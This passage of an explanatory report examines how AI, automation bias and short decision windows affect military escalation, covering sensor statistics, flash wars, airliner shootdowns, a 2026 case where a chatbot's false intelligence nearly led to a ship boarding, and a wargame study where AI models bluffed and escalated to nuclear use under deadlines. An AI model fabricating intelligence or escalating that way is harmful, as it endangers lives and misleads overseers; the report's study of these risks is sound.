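A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes its mistakes for different reasons. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first. If it also raises the alarm, the chance that an attack is under way rises to about 94 per cent, and if it stays silent, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. In either case, the right decision doesn't depend on which weapons the two leaders have. If consulting the second sensor takes five minutes, a leader with nine minutes has time to do it, unlike a leader with three.

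Good warning systems can also calm a crisis when they give no alarm. In this example, if the first system does not sound, the chance of attack drops from 5 per cent to about half a per cent. A government that trusts its sensors can then leave its aircraft on the ground while talks continue, which also worries its rival less.

The error rates are hard to know. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train software for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated data, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. Conventional missile launches are much more common, and recent wars have produced plenty of recordings. But the first hour of a war may look different from later fighting, particularly if the attacker has studied the defender's sensors and is trying to fool them.

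The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system makes a judgement. A system that made one every hour, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would give about 12 false alarms over ten quiet days. Officers would soon stop trusting it and might ignore a real alarm.

### Why haste makes automation bias worse

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point and the general public, describes people with automation bias as monitoring both the system and the task less than the system's accuracy and the task's importance warrant. So an officer who follows a very reliable system on a minor matter may be making sensible use of limited time, but the same trust would be a mistake if the system were unproven and the decision could start a war.

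People with this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its advice when it is wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The operator of an American Patriot air-defence battery made the second mistake in Iraq in March 2003, when the battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery required human approval for each shot, but the operator accepted the wrong identification, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre's report for the think tank Center for a New American Security.

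Haste strengthens the bias toward accepting a machine's answer, because accepting it takes less time than rejecting it. An officer can approve an alert with one click, but to reject it must find contrary evidence, judge whether it is good enough and explain the decision to a superior. If time runs out first, the machine's answer stands. The officer may also expect more blame for overriding a correct warning than for passing on a false one, since only overriding a correct warning could leave a fleet undefended.

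*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists time pressure, heavy mental workload and high stakes as conditions that strengthen automation bias, and a crisis command post has all three. Direct evidence is still limited, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a small pathology experiment, found that participants relied somewhat more on AI advice when they were short of time.

The software may also influence people before it recommends anything. Afzal (2026) notes in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* that analysts increasingly start from material that software has already filtered and ranked, rather than from the raw images. Analysts can't easily question the omission of a photograph they never saw.

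Automation bias also makes a second opinion less valuable. Suppose the warning system sounds, an officer reviews the alert for ten seconds and agrees with it, and the leader hears that a human has confirmed it. If the officer checked the evidence independently and was as accurate as the second sensor above, the chance of an attack would be 94 per cent. If the officer just accepted the system's conclusion, it would still be 49 per cent. The briefing would sound the same in both cases, so the leader should ask what evidence the officer checked.

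### Permission to fire in advance

A leader who may have only three minutes, or none, might delegate firing authority to a commander or a machine beforehand.

Leaders have good reasons to grant permission to fire before a crisis. An attacker might cut communications with headquarters or kill the people who would otherwise give the order. A ship under missile attack may not have time to ask anyone. Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that the US Navy's Phalanx gun can be set to find and shoot down incoming missiles automatically because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Granting permission early also gives lawyers and commanders time to argue about its limits, which they would not have under attack.

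Delegating some decisions to machines gives political leaders more time. If a ship's automated guns, such as the Phalanx, can stop a missile by themselves, the crew survives and the president has time to find out who fired it and why. The Phalanx destroys the incoming missile but doesn't attack the base that launched it. Permission to attack that base in return is much more dangerous, because it takes the decision to widen the fighting away from the president.

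A firing rule that works well in war can be dangerous in a diplomatic crisis. Suppose a crew may shoot at any aircraft that comes within 30 kilometres and ignores radio calls. In wartime, perhaps nine out of ten such aircraft would be attacking. In a crisis, pilots may fly close to a rival's ships to test them or show resolve, and only one in 50 might be attacking. About 98 per cent of the shots fired under the rule would then be mistaken, compared with 10 per cent in wartime, even if the radar worked equally well in both cases.

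Leaders can issue stricter rules when a crisis begins, but the new orders have to reach every ship and machine, including any that are keeping radio silence. The stricter rules also leave crews more exposed if an attack does come. A commander who has trained for years under the wartime rules may reasonably ask why the government wants to restrict the crew in the most dangerous week.

Scharre says that people can follow guidance as vague as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." They may not know exactly what it means, but they understand what their superiors are worried about and can interpret an odd event with that in mind. He is not sure AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. A programmer who had to write the instruction as a distance, a speed and a confidence score would leave out much of what makes it useful.

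Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"?* that automated self-defence could in some circumstances amount to delegating the start of a war to a machine, for example through clashes between underwater drones or automatic responses to a cyber attack. A government might do this without any minister approving a policy of letting machines start wars, simply by granting a series of narrow permissions, each sensible for the defence of one ship or network.

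Horowitz raises the serious objection that leaders generally avoid limiting their own options, because they want to control whether a conflict escalates. Militaries also want weapons that work, so they test them and have good reason to keep an unreliable system away from important decisions. A confident government is therefore unlikely to knowingly hand over the decision to go to war.

His argument is less reassuring about smaller decisions, which leaders may never see as choices about war. It also assumes that a government can keep its own pace when its rival speeds up. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre finds strong support among American officers for keeping humans in control, but he expects competition to push humans out of some kinds of fighting anyway,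 especially where a few seconds decide who survives.

### From flash crash to flash war

A *flash war* is fighting that begins or spreads through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can stop it. Nobody has seen one. Scharre compares it to flash crashes in financial markets, in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and elsewhere.

The best-known crash took place on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's automated program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. This "hot-potato" trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few outside buyers wanted the contracts.

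E-Mini prices fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) that the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel their orders.

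A military version might begin with two navies' drones patrolling the same strait. One drone's software classifies a radar beam as preparation for an attack and starts jamming it. The other side's software treats jamming as a hostile act and fires. That shot raises the alert level of every drone in the area, which allows them to fire sooner, and several do. As in the market, each program reacts to the others, and the added activity makes them all react more strongly. By the time an officer on either side has understood the first alert, each side may have lost a dozen drones.

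The exchange could stop the crash because all trading in the contract passed through it and the traders had accepted its rules beforehand. Two hostile militaries have no such exchange between them, so each would have to stop its own weapons without knowing whether the other would do the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, but it warns that unless all sides halt, human involvement may only delay escalation.

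A five-second pause would also be of little use in a war. The pause worked in 2010 because other traders were ready to buy as soon as the price stopped falling. Two governments would need hours to learn what had happened and agree to stop. Exchanges can also cancel clearly mistaken trades, but governments can't reverse an attack that has sunk a ship.

Having a human supervise the machines may not solve the problem. In the CNAS report, Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a series of equipment faults and automatic responses happened within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They were at their controls the whole time, but their instruments didn't show what was wrong.

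He also points out that people tend to make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of the same software may all make the same one. If one sailor in a hundred would fire at a harmless radar beam, most ships will hold fire. But drones that share a software fault may all fire together, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the sailors on average.

A flash war could happen without autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a two-hour war in the western Pacific that ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. Neither side has fully autonomous weapons, and each believes it is defending itself against an imminent attack. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it describes how leaders might approve every step and still be unable to explain afterwards why they fought.

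### When flight time sets the pace

The comparison with a stock market works best where weapons reach their targets almost at once. Each round of fighting takes as long as the decision to fire plus the weapon's travel time, and automation shortens only the decision.

Suppose two fleets are 900 kilometres apart and fire subsonic cruise missiles that take an hour to arrive. If officers need five minutes to decide, one round lasts 65 minutes. A computer that decides instantly reduces this to 60 minutes, which is still too slow for a flash war. If two drones are close enough for a shot to arrive in five seconds, a round with a five-minute human decision lasts 305 seconds. A computer that decides in one second reduces this to six seconds, allowing about 50 rounds in the time people would need for one.

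Flash wars are therefore most plausible among drone swarms, in jamming and cyber attacks, and between forces patrolling very close to each other. They are much less plausible between distant missile forces. When a weapon takes an hour to arrive, firing back in the first second usually brings little advantage over firing back in the twentieth minute, unless the retaliating weapons are about to be hit.

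Political leaders still have to decide to escalate before a fast skirmish becomes a large war. Two governments can lose a dozen drones in ten seconds and then spend a week arguing about it. Leaders are also under less pressure to retaliate when nobody has died. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized one of the navy's underwater drones that December.

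But Leys also thinks leaders may send drones on patrols they would have considered too risky for pilots. If an incident between drones were a tenth as likely to start a war as one between piloted aircraft, but there were 20 times as many incidents, the overall risk would double.

A skirmish can also be a warning of a larger attack. A government that loses a dozen drones has to work out whether the shots were a malfunction or the start of a disabling first strike. If its aircraft are crowded onto a few airfields and its rival has fast weapons, it may feel it can't take a week to find out.

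### Moves that nobody ordered

Governments in a crisis watch each other's forces for signs of intent. A ship that turns back may be a concession, and a shot across the bow may be a warning. These signals mean something only if the other side believes a person with authority chose them.

Automation makes a rival's signals harder to read. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival wants a settlement or is planning an attack. A rival that wanted a settlement would pull back its drone patrols four times out of five, and one planning an attack would do so only once in five. If the patrols pull back, the government should put the chance that its rival wants a settlement at 80 per cent. But suppose the patrol software would have brought the drones home half the time anyway, to refuel or avoid bad weather. The same withdrawal then raises the estimate to only 60 per cent, even if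 the rival meant it as a concession.

An enemy can also misread threats. If a leader orders a drone to fly close to an enemy ship as a warning, the enemy may take it for a navigation error and ignore it. The leader might then send a stronger warning, which the enemy could mistake for an attack.

One of Leys's five crisis scenarios shows how this could ruin a negotiation. During tensions in the South China Sea, an autonomous American combat aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained their behaviour. Each government accuses the other of starting the fighting.

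By the time the two sides destroy much of each other's satellite communications in the first days of the war, the United States has sent out a few stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. One submersible, which has no way to learn of it, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit they can't recall the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China ends the talks.

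The submersible in this story followed its orders exactly. The orders suited a war in which communications might fail, but they gave the United States no way to stop its weapons when peace talks began. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be spared the threatened harm if it complies. American negotiators could not guarantee that the weapons would hold fire, even if they sincerely promised it.

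The scenario is only an illustration, and a navy could avoid its most dangerous feature by programming a submersible to stop attacking after a set number of days unless it received a new order. An enemy could then neutralise the submersible by jamming its communications until the time ran out, so the navy would give up some military value to keep its promises believable.

Uncertainty about whether anyone ordered a shot can also help governments avoid escalation. Leys suggests that a government looking for a way out of a crisis could accept the explanation that an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned, even if it could not check this. If nobody chose to fire, there is less need to retaliate. But a government that fired deliberately could give the same excuse, so it will probably work less well the second time.

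### India and Pakistan

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days after militants killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Nur Khan, a Pakistani airbase in Rawalpindi. The base was one of 11 military installations India targeted, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025).

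Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile might carry a nuclear warhead, as NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds to React* reported. He told the Pakistani channel Geo News that a mistake could have led to nuclear war. Sanaullah has a political interest in portraying the Indian attack as reckless, and press reports of his remarks include no technical evidence for the figure.

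Short distances and fast missiles can leave leaders little time to decide. A BrahMos missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre a second, so it covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes. A ground radar may not detect a low-flying missile until it is a few tens of kilometres away, which would leave well under a minute before impact.

At this distance, the software from the ten-minute example is too slow, since the missile would land before its one minute of analysis ended. Even instant analysis would leave only 45 seconds, which is hardly enough time to reach a prime minister by phone. With an hour's warning, cutting the analysis from six minutes to one would leave 59 minutes instead of 54, a small improvement. Faster analysis helps leaders most between these extremes, when slower analysis would use up most of the warning but faster analysis leaves time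 to consult someone.

Faster analysis also couldn't have answered the question Sanaullah described, because a radar track shows a missile's position and speed but not what is inside its warhead. Software could estimate the likely contents from past Indian behaviour and the choice of target, but the estimate would still be a guess.

A state this close to its enemy can seek more time to decide before the launch, by watching for preparations, or after the impact, by making sure it can take a hit and still respond. Pakistan learned within moments of the impact that the warhead was conventional. Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as states that might be tempted to rely on automation rather than seek more time.

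How much AI contributed to the pressure in 2025 is unclear. Afzal writes that both countries increasingly relied on surveillance systems that combined live data with older intelligence, and that rapid detection sped up the cycle of alerts in at least one phase. She does not identify the systems or say how much time they saved, and she accepts that political leaders kept control. The missile's speed and the short distance are enough to explain the 30 to 45 seconds Sanaullah described.

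The fighting ended on 10 May after mainly US-led diplomacy and contact between the two armies' directors of military operations. *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) describes the crisis as a limited war in which nuclear deterrence did not collapse. This supports the view that leaders can stop a fast exchange of fire before it becomes a full-scale war. But Akhtar argues that India is testing how far it can go, assuming Pakistan will absorb the punishment. That assumption becomes more dangerous if a Pakistani officer has less than a minute to decide whether the next missile is conventional or nuclear.

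## Have rushed firing decisions or machine errors brought states close to war?

Air-defence crews shot down airliners in 1988 and 2020 because they mistook them for attackers and believed they had almost no time to decide. People, not AI, made both decisions. In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Officials found the error before anyone reached the ship, and none of the three mistakes started a war.

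### July 1988: Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, in the last weeks of the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, on a route that passed almost directly over the ship.

The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings. The cruiser's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track targets and guide missiles, had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming down towards them. One sailor had seen a code the Americans associated with Iranian fighters, probably because his equipment was still set to the airfield and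 had picked up a military plane there. Another then called out that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty thought this sailor, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while the gunboat battle continued. His crew radioed warnings, but many went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor, and the pilots did not answer the others. An officer suggested the plane might be a commercial flight. Rogers let it come closer than the distance at which he had planned to shoot, then launched two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

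Rogers could have stopped the attack, and so could his superior, who agreed to it on condition that the crew warn the aircraft first. But the superior relied on information from the Vincennes. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew trusted each other over correct data from the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. This is also a fair argument for better software, since a program could have pointed out that the aircraft they took for a descending fighter was climbing.

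Such mistakes have continued despite better equipment. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile.

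Iran called the 1988 attack deliberate but did not start a wider war with the United States. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, and the US Navy had destroyed several of its ships that April. Retaliating within the hour would not have saved any Iranian forces. About two weeks later, Iran accepted the United Nations' terms for a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the attack helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was about to fully enter the war with Iraq, in which case the mistake may have shortened that war.

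The navy investigated itself, and the published version of its report left out that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, the top American military officer at the time, did not admit this until 1992.

### January 2020: Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Five days later, at about two in the morning Tehran time, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences then expected the Americans to strike back, probably with cruise missiles. Iran did not close the airspace over Tehran, and flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. with 176 people on board.

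According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, a Revolutionary Guard missile crew near Tehran had moved its launcher and failed to realign it. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like a target approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders required him to wait for approval, but he fired without it, and fired again about half a minute later.

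The commander of the Guard's aerospace force said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline suggests he had somewhat longer, though still less than a minute. Iran's civilian and military leaders could have grounded civilian flights at any point in the four hours between their missile attack and the airliner's departure. Had they done so, it would have mattered much less that one launcher was facing the wrong way.

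Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the aircraft, then admitted it. Canada also investigated, because many of the victims had been travelling there. Its government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. The team blamed senior officials as well as the crew, and complained that Iran had provided little evidence for its account. The explanation that the launcher was misaligned therefore depends largely on Iran's own statements.

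The shootdown did not lead to war, partly because both governments were already stepping back. Iran's missile attack on American forces had killed no Americans, and President Trump said later that day that Iran appeared to be standing down. The airliner also belonged to a country outside the dispute, and many of the dead were Iranians, so the United States had no reason to retaliate. The disaster is good evidence of how a frightened crew can misfire, but we can learn little from it about how a government would respond if a rival killed its people by mistake.

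### Spring 2026: the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), relying on unnamed sources, revealed the report's circulation in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published on CNN's website on 18 September.

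The error began when an analyst working for US special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says military officials treated it as regular intelligence.

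The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer might question an answer in a chat window, but the same answer in the usual format looks as if a trained analyst has already weighed it. Mixing public and secret material could also have made one program's guess look like a conclusion on which two sources agreed.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Four sources described the plans to CNN, whose article is quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed troops were preparing to board, and two sources said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called it off. No shot was fired, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime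 Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government tool, though a former official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly commercial ones "wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks anyone made before the intelligence reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake.

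Unlike in 1988 and 2020, the haste was probably in the analysis. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and several said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.

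The operation itself was slower, because a boarding party has to travel to a ship and climb onto it. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers less than 700 kilometres in a day, so it can't get far in a few minutes. Officials had time to ask where the claim about the cargo had come from. If commanders had passed the same claim to a missile crew with the ship in range, the crew might have destroyed the ship before anyone asked. We don't know whether the late check was a routine step before a boarding, which would probably catch the next error too, or happened only because one official was suspicious.

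### The official response

The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An unnamed defence official told The Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

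Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported their letter on 23 September. The senators also asked about reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated data in the Minab school strike. Their letter cites public reports for both incidents, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either one. The letter therefore doesn't independently confirm CNN's story, although all three senators sit on committees that could demand the classified record.

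The Pentagon may have had few people available to prevent such errors. In February 2026, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The auditors were not investigating the ship incident, and even a fully staffed office might not have caught one analyst's mistake.

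China's reaction is hard to judge as well. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. They were speaking months after the boarding was called off, so their calm tone doesn't show how Beijing would have responded if armed Americans had boarded a Chinese ship.

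### Did it "almost start a war"?

This phrase comes from one unnamed source, the same person who called the intelligence "entirely false". The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The Daily Beast attributed it to "insiders", and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* claimed that the report had almost started World War III. The sources' accounts support a narrower claim, that American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship for a false reason.

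A war would have started only if the boarding had gone ahead, China had responded with force, and the United States had used force in return. Each government could have stopped along the way.

In April 2026, during the same war, a US destroyer disabled the Iranian-flagged Touska by firing into its engine room, and American forces then seized it. Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon said the ship was carrying Chinese chemicals used to make ballistic missiles. Iran responded with drone attacks, but China did not go to war. The case is only partly comparable to boarding a Chinese ship over an invented cargo, which would have been a greater insult.

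A closer precedent is from 1993, when American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks. China was furious, but it used the delay to arrange an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals.

### Do accidents cause wars?

The historian Michael Howard wrote in *The Causes of Wars* (1983) that he had not found an accidental war in the historical record. The United States and China have avoided war after worse errors than the one in 2026. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials blamed bad maps and target databases that did not show the embassy at its current address. Many Chinese people did not believe them, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings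 in China, but the two countries settled the matter with apologies and compensation.

Schelling argued that accidents lead to war only through decisions. His argument fits these cases well, and it also explains what I think is the strongest counterexample to Howard's claim.

 

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never took place. Their radar and sonar operators had misread their instruments in bad weather. Within hours their commander, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson could have heeded that warning and waited, but he ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that day. Congress soon passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use force there. Johnson's officials had drafted a similar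 resolution months earlier, so the false report gave them an occasion for a step they were already considering.

An error is therefore more dangerous when a government already wants a reason to fight. Better sensors would help less in such a case than they would have helped Rogers, because in Johnson's case people on the destroyers already had doubts.

The number of harmless accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If one serious error in 50 led to war, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing 20 such errors in a row without a war. Twenty harmless errors are therefore too small a sample to show that the next one will be safe.

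Most of these errors also happened when the injured side could wait without endangering its forces. Iran would not have saved its forces by attacking the US Navy on the afternoon of 3 July 1988, and China would not have lost its air force by protesting for a week about a boarded ship. After a mistaken shot, the injured side would find it harder to hold back if both sides feared a disabling first strike.

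The Cuban missile crisis offers a test closer to those conditions. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. This is good evidence that leaders can hold back even after a deadly, unauthorised shot at the height of a crisis. But Kennedy could put off the decision until the next morning, which he would have found much harder if his advisers had told him that his own forces might not survive the night.

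## What do wargames and experiments show about deadlines and machine advice?

Researchers can study the effect of time pressure by changing the deadline in a wargame. In one detailed study, AI models played the leaders, and one of the three models escalated far more in games with a deadline. But those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not have been the cause. Experienced human players have tended to look for ways to slow a crisis down. In an aircraft-identification test, young people rejected an AI's correct advice much more often than they followed its wrong advice.

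### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

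In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal to announce and an action to take. The two can differ, so the model can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over.

The models choose from 30 actions, based on the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities, but showed the models only the descriptions, not the scores. All-out conventional war scores 100, a small nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. Each action at 125 and above, where the nuclear steps begin, has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moves it up one to three steps. Only the side that has the accident knows it was unintended.

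Territory decides the winner. In each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gains. A large enough lead ends the game at once. In nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

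### What happened under deadlines

The table leaves out wins in games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines hardly changed Claude's average action, and its highest action in a typical game was about 850 with or without them. Its win rate, which does not measure escalation, fell from 100 to 33 per cent, largely because GPT-5.2 had changed. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent. It lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three with deadlines. Under deadlines, those three games account for half of GPT-5.2's wins and most of Claude's losses.

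Only one of the three models, GPT-5.2, escalated much more in the games with deadlines. Its median peak action rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached 450 or more in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, which would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a small nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

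The average scores are hard to interpret because the steps are so uneven. Nine turns at zero and one at 1,000 average 100, the same as ten turns of all-out conventional war. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, but he counts every action scored at 450 or more, including threats against cities. The figure may therefore overstate how often a model actually used a nuclear weapon.

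Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser choice to 1,000. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several nuclear strikes (725) in the other. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but its results section and appendices show that it did not.) The same accident would have done far less damage if GPT-5.2 had not already escalated so far.

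Gemini made its choice by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to launch a nuclear attack. In another game with that scenario, Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war that the action was meant to prevent. Claude opened by pulling its forces back to their starting positions, the mildest action any model chose in the tournament, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude later escalated gradually and won. The deadline and the alarming briefing were the same in both games, so the outcome depended a good deal on which models were playing.

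### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he did not vary the deadlines separately from the scenarios. The open-ended games were mainly about alliances and shifts in power. In the deadline games, the models competed for minerals, faced a military standoff, or were warned of an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow their government. In his briefing for the nuclear attack scenario, Payne wrote that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model might well escalate after reading that, however many turns it had left.

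One footnote in the paper quotes GPT-5.2 on turn 40 of a game against Gemini in the mineral dispute, so Payne seems to have run this scenario at least once without its 15-turn limit. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, but its stated aim was still to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". This fits Payne's view that the deadline made the difference. But it is a single game, and GPT-5.2's nuclear strike on turn 15 came against a different opponent, Claude.

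The sample is small. If deadlines had no effect, a swing as large as GPT-5.2's, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

A deadline in this game also differs from a short decision window in a real crisis. It created a last turn, after which the opponent could no longer retaliate, but it did not require the models to answer any faster. Because the more escalatory action gains territory and territory decides the winner, a losing player has a strong incentive to escalate on the last turn. GPT-5.2 may simply have been playing well. A president who used a nuclear weapon on the last day of negotiations could still face retaliation afterward.

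The players also couldn't negotiate a settlement. A game could end only in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit. A model could propose a ceasefire, but only by taking an action that would lose it territory if the other side kept fighting. No model ever chose this or any of the other seven concessions. Payne finds that "somewhat alarming". It may reveal something about the models, but one would also expect it under rules that penalize concessions. The tournament therefore can't show how much an extra day of talks would help.

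Payne's practical advice holds even if these questions stay unsettled. He recommends testing a model under different time frames, because one that looks restrained in an open-ended test may behave very differently when it faces a final deadline. GPT-5.2 is a clear case of this, and one such case is enough to justify the precaution.

### Why do language models escalate?

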